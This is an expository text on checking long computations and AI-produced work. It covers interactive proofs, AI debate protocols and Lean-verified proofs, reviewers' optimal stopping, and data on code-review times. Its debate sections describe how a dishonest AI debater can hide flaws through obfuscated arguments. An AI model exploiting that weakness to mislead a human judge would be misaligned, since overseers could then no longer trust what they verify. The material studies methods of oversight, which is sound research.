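Interactive proofs do not need a fixed text. The verifier asks a series of random questions, and the prover has to answer each one before seeing the next. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017, the full version of a 2008 paper) uses this method to check long computations with only a reasonable amount of extra work for the prover.

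Their main tool is the sum-check protocol, which verifies the total of a very large number of terms. Suppose the prover has to add up the values of g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the correct total is 9, but the prover claims 10.

1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The correct answer is 7x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9. To get 10, the prover must send a wrong formula, such as 8x + 1.
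2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41, while the correct figure is 36.
3. The verifier asks for g(5, y) as a formula in y. The correct answer is 16y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 36. To get 41, the prover sends another wrong formula, such as 21y + 10.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, for which the prover's formula gives 73. The verifier then calculates g(5, 3) directly, gets 58 and rejects the claim.

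A cheating prover escapes detection only if the verifier's random value falls where the wrong line crosses the correct one, which is at most one value per round. If the verifier chooses from a million values, the chance of escaping detection over two rounds is at most about two in a million. With two variables the protocol saves no work, but with 30 the total has about a billion terms, and the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one calculation of g.

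Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to a circuit, which is a network of simple additions and multiplications arranged in layers. The prover starts by claiming an output. Each value in a layer depends on two values in the layer before it, so a claim about the encoded values of one layer can be written as a large sum over the previous layer. The sum-check protocol reduces that sum to a claim about a single encoded value in the previous layer. The verifier repeats this layer by layer until the remaining claim is about the input. If the claimed output was wrong, this final claim is almost certainly wrong too, and the verifier can detect that by reading the input.

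For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and d layers, the verifier's time is

n × poly(d, log S)

where "poly" means some fixed power of the quantities in brackets. As in Freivalds's check of a matrix product, the verifier reads the whole input but does not repeat the computation. The verifier also reads the prover's messages for every layer and needs a short description of the circuit. If the circuit is too irregular for a short description, someone has to read all of it in advance, which takes about as long as running it.

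The number of layers measures how far the steps depend on each other. Adding a billion numbers in pairs takes only 30 layers. A chain of a billion steps, each using the result of the one before, has a billion layers, and checking it this way would take at least as long as redoing it. Later protocols avoid this slowdown for any computation that runs in polynomial time. But they are secure only against provers with limited computing power, and they rest on unproved assumptions in cryptography.

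### When the computation includes human judgement

All of these methods need an exact mathematical description of what the verifier is checking. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract written by an AI model. Whether each passage is right depends on a lawyer's judgement, which nobody can write out as a circuit, so a protocol can only use the lawyer's answers to questions.

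Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had earlier proved that no interactive proof can handle every computation of this kind. If the result depends on all the lawyer's answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider computations whose result stays the same when a small share ε of the answers is wrong. The number of human judgements the verifier needs is then roughly proportional to 1/ε. If the contract's overall verdict would stay the same despite errors in 1 per cent of its passages, the number would be some multiple of 100, however long the contract was. Random sampling also needs few checks when the errors that can be tolerated are a fixed share of the work.

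### Cross-examination

Debate adds a second prover. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human judge decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second objects to one step that calls an outside library. The dispute narrows to which version of the library the company uses, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

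In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge would need to read. They call the two systems Alice and Bob, and assume the task is a circuit whose gates each turn two bits into one. In the simplest version, called cross-examination, Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then either accepts the result or names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, looks up its value and two inputs, and checks that single step.

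This works because a wrong result must come from at least one wrong step. If a gate's value is wrong, either it does not follow from its inputs or one of those inputs is also wrong. Tracing wrong inputs backwards eventually leads to the original data, which the judge can look up, so some gate must fail the check. If all of Alice's values are correct, every gate passes and Bob cannot win by naming one.

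For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most

log₂ s + 3

bits. The logarithm is the length of the gate's number, and the other three bits are the gate's value and its inputs. A million gates need about 23 bits, since 20 bits are enough to number them all. A billion gates need about 33. The circuit has grown a thousandfold and the reading by less than half, which gives an average exponent of 0.05.

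The judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million. Each bit read can send the judge to one of two places next, so a judge who reads 10 bits can reach at most 1,023 places, and some of the million input bits would never affect the decision. Letting the judge choose places at random and make occasional mistakes saves at most about three bits.

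Although the judge reads only 23 bits, Alice still has to write a million values, and Bob has to find the mistake among them. The proof assumes that both have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open question whether the same growth holds in debates between real language models.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can find the wrong gate by repeating the calculation, because Alice has written all of it down. Writing out every step may be impossible for an argument with billions of parts. In a recursive debate, Alice instead splits a claim into a few sub-claims, Bob picks one to dispute, and Alice splits that one further. The debaters write out only one branch of the argument, but Bob must know which branch contains the flaw.

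Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can exploit this, a difficulty known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose x is a 600-digit product of two large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Fast tests show that x is not prime, so Alice and Bob both know that one of the ten claims is false, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. If the smaller factor has 300 digits, Bob would have to guess the right range about 300 times in a row, with each chosen range split into ten again.

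One solution, from 2024, is to make Alice write out the complete argument, which gives up most of the saving for the debaters. In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, Bob estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a human judges the last one. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate is, but only if she gets the direction right.

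In the example, Bob would give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, and will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice splits that range into ten again, Bob's next estimate is off by about one point. Alice can't earn much from a flaw that neither side can locate, so Bob wins.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by expressing doubt about many of their parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. (The 2025 version's definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and the 2026 version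 corrects it.) A correct but unstable argument loses, so someone would have to review it another way.

The amount of computation Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of sub-claims, q. The formula for it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The protection against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so Alice could still win on a particular one.

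### How much an argument depends on each part

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol in which Bob no longer needs to estimate probabilities. Its example is an AI-written research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

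Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two-thirds, support the assumption. If there is really no majority, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26 per cent chance of picking one she is wrong about. Ten random picks give him a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. He would need about the same number of picks for 99,000 papers if Alice again claimed a two-thirds majority.

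Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule it out. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses immediately. Alice therefore has to find an argument with a wider margin.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, which also describes the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. A set of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers to them would change the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that the sub-claims can have if no weight is negative and the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1.

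With 66 of 99 papers in favour, the smallest sensitive sets contain 17 supporting papers. Each of the 66 therefore gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If two-thirds of a very large number of papers are in favour, ρ is about 4. With 50 of 99 in favour, a single supporting paper is a sensitive set, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

Bob picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to these weights. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive set whose weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one of them.

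The debate can then split the chosen sub-claim in the same way. After d levels, a human judges the last claim, which is one of Alice's wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The debaters have to repeat the process about ρ^d times to have a good chance of exposing a false conclusion, or about 3ρ^d times for a 95 per cent chance.

| Levels | Final claims in the full argument (99 per split) | ρ^d if ρ is 4 | ρ^d if ρ is 50 |
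|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 50 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | 125,000 |

If each claim splits into q parts, the full argument has q^d final claims, and ρ^d grows as that number to the power of ln ρ / ln q. With 99 parts, this exponent is 0.30 when ρ is 4 and 0.85 when ρ is 50. With three levels and a ρ of 4, a 95 per cent chance takes 191 runs. If a person needs ten minutes to judge the last claim in each run, that is 32 hours of work. Judging all 970,299 final claims at the same rate would take about 80 working years.

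Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose a tree of claims has d levels, every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every final claim is a different question. With m judgements, the probability of accepting a true conclusion then exceeds the probability of accepting at least one false conclusion by at most m/ρ^d. A checker who accepts true conclusions and rejects false ones 95 per cent of the time therefore needs at least 0.9ρ^d judgements, or 58 in the three-level example where ρ is 4.

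This lower bound covers judgements by Bob as well as by the human. If Bob can predict what the human would say, the 2024 protocol needs only one answer from the human, but the debaters must work through all 970,299 claims. The lower bound therefore applies to the total work of checking, and human review time could be much less.

Many kinds of work are as sensitive as possible. If a proof needs all 99 of its lemmas, an error in any one can overturn it, so ρ is 99 and the exponent is 1. Software can be similar, but the programmer may be able to add redundancy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that Alice could supply enough tests that together make a convincing case for the code, even if Bob doubts each one.

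### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A more practical way for mathematicians to avoid reading a long proof is to have a computer check it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

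A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. People had to make sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it more than a year earlier.

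Computers did most of the rest of the checking. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which showed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and therefore had no hidden extra assumption.

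On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter than the previous one but with identical theorem statements. Someone who only wanted to know whether the theorem was true had to read the same statement and axioms for either version, so the growth exponent for that reading is zero. Unlike the verifier of a PCP, the computers still had to go through every line. One run on the shorter version, with six different proof checkers, took five hours.

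By contrast, the referees of the Kepler proof still could not certify all of its calculations after about four years. The Lean check, however, benefited from years of earlier work on the library and the proof checkers.

With this method, the reader has to trust the program that checks the proof instead of the proof itself. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that a bug in Lean could make a very short bogus proof appear valid. Lean's developers fixed the bug. To guard against similar problems, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers on the Riemann proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

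Understanding the proof is a different kind of review, and the time it takes depends heavily on the proof's length. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 400 words a page and an average reading speed, reading them once would take about 7,000 hours, or three and a half working years. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still took the central inequality from the Lean code without proving it.

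### From bits to minutes

The 23 bits in a cross-examination are a poor guide to a person's review time. Twenty of them just locate the disputed step, which a computer could display at once. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to learn what the task is about and ten minutes to judge the disputed step. Review then takes 40 minutes whether the task has a million steps or a billion. The exponent relating review time to task length is therefore zero, and the logarithmic growth in the number of bits makes no practical difference.

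That calculation assumes the reviewer can judge the step without much context. A gate has only two inputs, but a decision in a design document might have to fit with a fixed fraction of the earlier decisions. The time needed to judge that one decision would then grow in proportion to the length of the project, as it does for a sampled step. Alice could break the decision into smaller steps with a few premises each, but she would then have to write a much longer argument.

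The reviewer also has to accept the way Alice splits each claim. In the example of the 99 papers, everyone agreed beforehand to use a majority vote. Li and colleagues assume that the rule for combining sub-claims is simple and that a person can easily tell whether a split is valid. For a claim such as "this company is a sound investment", the hardest part of the review could be deciding whether ten sub-claims about its debts, customers and managers settle the question, and the reviewer would have to make this kind of decision at every level of the debate.

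A debate can also fail without the reviewer noticing. If Bob overlooks an error or has no incentive to report it, the few claims that reach the reviewer may all be correct. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having two AI models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. A reviewer who checks a random sample does not depend on an honest opponent, but must read far more to find a single error.

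Provers do much of the work that verifiers are spared. Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Claude produced a version that a computer could check in 11 days. It had 13 million lines, or about 100,000 for each page of the original, presumably because it had to prove much of the background that Wiles could cite. An organisation might accept this extra work if computing is cheap and expert time is scarce. Walfish and Blumberg's *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* describes the progress of working systems for delegated computations as "from theoretical possibility to near practicality".

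Most office work also has no equivalent of the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which defines what a proof must show before anyone has found one. A client who asks for a market analysis usually hasn't defined which competitors matter or how accurate the forecasts should be. Someone would have to write those requirements down before a computer could check the analysis against them, and a person would still have to read all the requirements, as with the specification of seL4.

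## Reviewers who stop when more checking no longer pays

A reviewer with a long list of requirements may read half of it and approve the work. If the review has to reach a fixed level of assurance, we can ask how long that takes. If reviewers choose when to stop, the level of assurance depends on their choice, and the time they record shows how much checking they thought was worthwhile.

### The best time to stop

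In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo works out when a reviewer should stop checking an AI-written draft. The model has five quantities:

- q is the probability that the draft contains an error that matters.
- V is the time the reviewer spends checking, in minutes.
- κ is the average time it takes to find the error if there is one.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error that the reviewer finds.
- c is the time a missed error costs later, whoever has to deal with it. It is larger than R.

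The chance of finding an error within V minutes is again 1 − e^(−V/κ), so the expected total time is

V + q[(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + e^(−V/κ)c]

Each extra minute of checking saves less than the one before. The reviewer should stop when the next minute would save less than a minute later, which happens at

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is at or below q†, the reviewer should not check the draft at all.

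In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find (κ), ten to repair (R) and 600 to deal with later if the reviewer misses it (c). The threshold q† is 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes checking a draft with a 10 per cent chance of an error, and less than a minute on one with a 1 per cent chance. Either way, the chance that an error remains afterwards is 0.85 per cent. A better AI therefore saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more reliable until its error rate falls below the threshold.

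The formula is a special case of a result by Koopman (1957) on how to divide limited search effort among places where a target might be. A single draft corresponds to having only one place to search. When there are several, the best plan ignores places where the target is unlikely to be and leaves the same chance of a missed target in every place searched.

### Longer work

Lijo does not consider how the best checking time changes with the length of the work. The calculations in this part and the next extend the model and do not come from the paper.

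Suppose a task has L steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of an error, so that q = 1 − 0.99^L. Suppose also that κ again grows in proportion to length, say κ = 0.5L minutes, while R stays at 10 minutes and c at 600 minutes. The model then gives the following results.

| Steps | Chance of an error | Best checking time (minutes) | Chance of catching an error | Chance that an error remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
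| 10 | 10% | 12 | 91% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 101 | 87% | 8% |
| 300 | 95% | 198 | 73% | 25% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 83 | 15% | 85% |
| 1,180 | almost 100% | 0 | 0% | almost 100% |

Between 10 and 100 steps, checking time grows with an average exponent of 0.92, which is hard to distinguish from linear growth. The exponent falls to 0.62 between 100 and 300 steps. Checking time peaks at about 214 minutes near 450 steps, and between 300 and 1,000 steps the average exponent is −0.72.

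Longer tasks are harder to check in this model. At 1,000 steps, keeping the 91 per cent chance of catching an error would take about 1,200 minutes. The reviewer spends only 83 because finding an error takes 500 minutes on average at that length and saves only 590. At about 1,180 steps, finding an error takes as much time as it saves, so the reviewer stops checking. The work almost certainly contains an error by then, but beyond that length, looking for it would take more time than dealing with the damage later.

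Review time can fall much sooner if the reviewer misjudges the error rate. Suppose the reviewer knows from experience that about 10 per cent of this agent's 10-step tasks contain an error, and assumes the same for its 100-step tasks. The best checking time for a 100-step task then appears to be 6 minutes instead of 101. The reviewer spends half as long checking a 100-step task as a 10-step one, and 56 per cent of the 100-step tasks are released with an error.

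Lijo calculates the cost of this kind of over-trust for drafts of a fixed length. If the reviewer thinks errors are m times rarer than they are, but still does some checking, the expected loss is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

With κ at five minutes and m at ten, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra errors add about 46 minutes later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten wastes only about 7 minutes. Showing that a draft needs no checking also takes a lot of work. To be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below a threshold of 0.85 per cent, someone would have to audit 352 similar drafts and find no errors.

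### What a missed error costs

The decline in checking time depends on the assumption that a missed error causes a loss of 600 minutes regardless of the task's length. A mistake in a longer project may do more damage, because more people rely on it or more later work has to change. Suppose the loss is instead 60 minutes per step, which is still 600 minutes for a 10-step task. The threshold q† then stays close to 0.83 per cent at every length. The best checking time rises from 12 minutes at 10 steps to 217 at 100 and 2,394 at 1,000. Its average exponent is 1.25 over the first tenfold increase in length, because errors also become more likely, and 1.04 over the second.

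If the time lost to a missed error grows more slowly than task length, checking time still falls eventually, but perhaps only at lengths that no reviewer will see. If that loss starts at the same 600 minutes and grows as the square root of length, checking time reaches zero at about 144,000 steps. Checking stops sooner if repair time grows with length. If repairs take one minute per step and a missed error still takes up 600 minutes, checking stops once tasks reach about 400 steps, because finding an error saves less and less time.

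Lijo also assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters. This is reasonable for a one-page brief but not for 1,000 steps, which would contain ten errors on average at 1 per cent per step. Researchers who study software reliability have proposed a similar formula that allows for many errors. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, give the version that Okumoto and Goel published in 1980. The best time to stop testing a program is

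t* = (1/b) ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

Here a is the expected number of faults, b is the rate at which testing finds each one, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of fixing a fault before and after release, and c₃ is the cost of testing per unit of time.

In the example, let a be 0.01L, 1/b be 0.5L minutes, and c₁ and c₂ be 10 and 600 minutes, and count each minute of testing as one minute. L cancels inside the logarithm, so t* = 0.5L × ln 11.8, or about 1.23 minutes per step. Review time is therefore proportional to length, and the reviewer catches about 92 per cent of errors at every length.

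| Steps | One error, costing 600 minutes | One error, costing 60 minutes per step | Many errors, costing 600 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 101 | 217 | 123 |
| 300 | 198 | 711 | 370 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 2,394 | 1,234 |

All three versions give 12 minutes of checking for a 10-step task, but at 1,000 steps they differ by a factor of nearly 30. The first column suits work in which one error does all the damage, such as a bid that the client will reject over a single wrong figure. The third suits a database in which each wrong entry causes a separate complaint.

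Ferguson and Hardwick (1989), in *Stopping rules for proofreading*, consider a proofreader who reads a manuscript several times. Each reading and each missed misprint has a cost. If the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events, the best plan is to fix the number of readings in advance, so finding many misprints on the first reading is no reason to add more readings.

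Suppose a manuscript averages one misprint per page, each reading catches 60 per cent of those left, reading a page takes two minutes and an overlooked misprint wastes 20 minutes. The first reading saves 12 minutes a page, the second 4.8 and the third 1.9, which is less than the two minutes it takes. Two readings are therefore best whether the manuscript has ten pages or 1,000, so review time again grows linearly with length. If some misprints were much harder to see than others, the third reading would catch fewer than this calculation predicts.

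Reviewers also have to estimate how many errors are left. Nagaraju and Fiondella applied the 1980 formula repeatedly to the test records of a program with 397 known faults, as if testing were still under way. Following the formula's first recommendation to stop would have cost 21 per cent more than stopping at the best possible moment. Testing for about two-thirds longer would have reduced the extra cost to 0.3 per cent, but nobody could have known at the time how long to wait.

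### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, and was worthwhile if the chance that the brief contained an error was above 4.5 per cent.

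When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but 96 per cent of reviews involved either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 per cent, three-quarters of reviews involved no checking. When the error rate was 5 per cent, 54 per cent of reviews covered every figure, and at 10 per cent and above, all of them did.

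The reviewer lost little by ignoring the option of partial checking. In a separate test that limited the number of lookups, one lookup caught 32 per cent of the planted errors, three caught 48 per cent and nine caught them all. Lijo estimates that a single lookup would have saved less than a minute per draft at a 2 per cent error rate, and about four minutes at 5 per cent, compared with checking nothing or checking everything.

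An all-or-nothing reviewer would produce a different curve on longer work. If each figure had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the costs stayed the same, checking everything would be worthwhile up to 159 figures, which would take 477 minutes to check, but not at 160. Review time would grow in proportion to the number of figures (an exponent of exactly one) and then drop to zero. Lijo's briefs all had nine figures, so the experiment did not test this.

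Lijo also tested over-trust by giving the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30 per cent and telling it that the rate was 3 per cent. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, no briefs did. At the experiment's stated time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft, but the missed errors added 135 minutes. Adding an instruction to treat such claims as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3 per cent figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

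These results don't establish how people behave. Lijo tested a single AI model and stated the costs in the instructions, so the model could work out the break-even point and follow it. Human reviewers rarely know the error rate or what a missed error will cost. They also get tired and tend to overlook rare errors even when looking for them. The experiment could not reproduce that last effect because none of the drafts at the 2 per cent error rate contained an error.

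Two experiments offer suggestive evidence about how people check AI answers. In one, cited by Lijo, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what is at stake. In the other, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) gave consultants a task they had chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes on average, and 84.5 per cent were right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26 minutes, and 60 per cent were right. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, but Lijo points out that people with accurate beliefs would also check very little if a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

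### Who pays for a missed error

The best stopping time depends on whose lost time is counted. In the 10-step example, a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time in total. If the reviewer personally loses only 60 of those minutes, the threshold rises to 10 per cent, just above the 9.6 per cent chance of an error, so the reviewer does no checking.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, study this conflict in a model where a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In their main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. A worker can therefore choose the best option for themselves and still leave the institution worse off than without AI.

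In their model, a small difference in the ability to spot errors can also change behaviour abruptly, so that one worker checks the AI's work while another of nearly equal ability does the task by hand or delegates it without checking. In a firm's records, this could look like random variation in review times, or like an effect of task length if the two workers handle tasks of different lengths.

### Queues and verification budgets

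A busy reviewer also has to consider the work that is waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the same logarithmic rule as Lijo, but give more weight to the reviewer's time as the queue grows. In one calculation, they made risky drafts more common while keeping the arrival rate the same. The risk at which checking became worthwhile rose from 11 to 33 per cent, so a draft with a 20 per cent chance of an error would get some checking before the change and none after it. Reviewers became less thorough as the work became riskier, even though they were neither lazy nor too trusting.

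In the 100-step example, suppose each minute of checking also delays other work by a minute. The best checking time then falls from 101 minutes to 66, and checking stops at about 590 steps instead of 1,180. So if a firm's agents take on longer tasks while its review queue grows, review time will rise more slowly with task length than it would with spare reviewers, and may not rise at all.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, replaces the gradual rule with a cut-off. The cost of verifying a task is

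c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

where w is the expert's wage, S_nm is the expert's stock of relevant experience and t_fb is the feedback latency, the time until the truth about the outcome becomes known. Latency can be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches, or years for an investment in a new company. A firm verifies the task only if c_H is below its verification budget B, the most it is willing to pay. If automation is cheap but verification exceeds the budget, the task falls into what the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have an incentive to use the work unverified.

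Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour, S_nm is 2 and the budget is $1,500. The firm will verify a task with a latency of 20 hours, which costs $1,000 to check, but not one with a latency of 40 hours, which costs $2,000. If latency grows in proportion to task length, the longest task the firm will verify has a latency of 30 hours. A more experienced expert would raise that limit, unless their wage rose just as fast. A law that made the firm pay for more of the harm its errors cause would also raise it, because the firm would be willing to spend more on verification.

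Latency differs from both task length and review time. A one-line investment decision, for example, can take years to prove right or wrong. The formula counts both the hours an expert spends checking and the period in which the firm is liable for an undetected error. It can't supply a growth exponent, but it suggests why the longest tasks may be missing from review records. If a firm omits tasks that nobody checked, the remaining data can't show how long those tasks would have taken to review.

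A budget can also be a time limit. Suppose a firm allows at most 100 minutes per review and its reviewers otherwise follow the rule in the first table. They would spend 100 minutes on both 100-step and 300-step tasks, and the chance of catching an error would fall from 86 per cent on the shorter tasks to 49 per cent on the longer ones.

Flat or falling review times are therefore not evidence that verification takes little effort unless someone also measures the errors reviewers miss. This applies to both GDPval's grading times and code-review logs, because the reviewers chose when to stop.

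## Recorded review times for code and AI-made work

Software teams have detailed records of reviews because their tools log every change to the code. On GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, a programmer submits a set of changes as a pull request, and colleagues comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it. The log shows how many lines changed and when each event happened, but not how long anyone spent reading, so most published comparisons of size and review duration use elapsed time. A study at Cisco is an exception, because the review software also recorded the hours spent reviewing.

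### Pull-request size and time to merge

*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) analysed 826,259 pull requests from 100 popular projects in ten programming languages. It measured time to merge, from the submission of a change to its inclusion in the main code. The median size was 22 lines, and the median time to merge was about 17 hours. The largest tenth of pull requests changed more than 381 lines each, and the slowest tenth took more than 318 hours each.

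They expected a moderate correlation between pull request size and time to merge but found a weak one, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.26. This measure is 1 if larger pull requests always take longer to merge and around 0 if there is no such tendency. The correlation ranged from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python and was almost the same for every day of the week. With so many pull requests, 0.26 is clearly above zero, so their conclusion that size and time to merge are unrelated goes too far.

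The published percentiles allow a rough estimate of how steeply time rises with size, which the correlation alone doesn't show. Between the median and the top tenth, size rises 17-fold and time to merge 18-fold, so the two are about equally spread out on a logarithmic scale. The growth exponent from a straight-line fit to the logarithms is therefore close to the correlation, about 0.27. With that exponent, a pull request with ten times as many lines would take about 1.9 times as long to merge. This estimate is calculated from the paper's figures and isn't one of its reported results. It assumes that the logarithms of both quantities are roughly normally distributed.

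Size would still explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of time. Among pull requests of the same size, one at the 75th percentile of time would take 18 times as long as one at the 25th. Making a change slightly smaller therefore does little to speed up its merge, as Kudrjavets and colleagues argue.

Comparing groups of projects can reverse the slope. In projects owned by Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Square, the median pull request had 43 lines and merged in 14 hours. In the other projects, it had 20 lines and merged in 17 hours. Larger pull requests tended to take longer within both groups, but the two pairs of medians give an exponent of −0.27. The companies probably merge faster for other reasons, such as deadlines and paid staff.

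### How little of the elapsed time is reading

Suppose a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and every pull request waits 17 hours before the reviewer opens it. A 22-line change takes about 3 minutes to read and a 381-line change takes about 57 minutes. Reading time grows linearly with the number of lines, but total elapsed time rises only from 17.1 hours to 18.0, an exponent of 0.02. The growth in reading time would be almost invisible in GitHub's records.

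The estimated exponent of 0.27 is much higher than 0.02, so something other than a single reading must make large changes take longer to review. Extra rounds of correction are a likely cause, because each round can add another wait. If a 22-line change needs one 17-hour round and a 381-line change needs two, the exponent is 0.24, even though reading adds hardly any time. Reviewers may also put off opening large changes.

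Using the 0.27 exponent to plan staffing could be a serious mistake. It implies that a change 100 times longer takes 3.5 times as many calendar hours, but the reviewer's working hours might have risen a hundredfold. Most of the data also comes from changes of a few hundred lines or fewer, and it includes only pull requests that eventually merged, so a huge change that took reviewers a week to reject would be missing.

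Some review tools record when a reviewer accepts a change, as well as when it merges. Kudrjavets and colleagues repeated their analysis on 401,790 reviews from eight projects that use such tools. The correlation between the size of a change and its time to acceptance ranged from 0.11 for LibreOffice, an office suite, to 0.32 for LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. In every project, it was within 0.02 of the correlation between size and time to merge. Delays between acceptance and merging therefore don't explain why the correlation is weak, but time to acceptance still includes the wait for a reviewer.

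Inconsistent terminology has added to the confusion about review time. Kudrjavets and colleagues note that an earlier GitHub study concluded that shorter pull requests are reviewed faster, but used "review latency" to mean the whole time from opening to closing. They also cite a Linux kernel study that found a link between the size of a change and the time to review it, but not the time to integrate it.

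### Patch size in a project with 21 teams

*Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (Witter dos Santos and Nunes, 2018) found a similar slope at a single company. It examined 8,329 reviews from a project to build an operating system for network routers and switches, which had 201 developers in 21 teams across four cities. The study measured duration as the number of days from when the code became available for review until the last approval.

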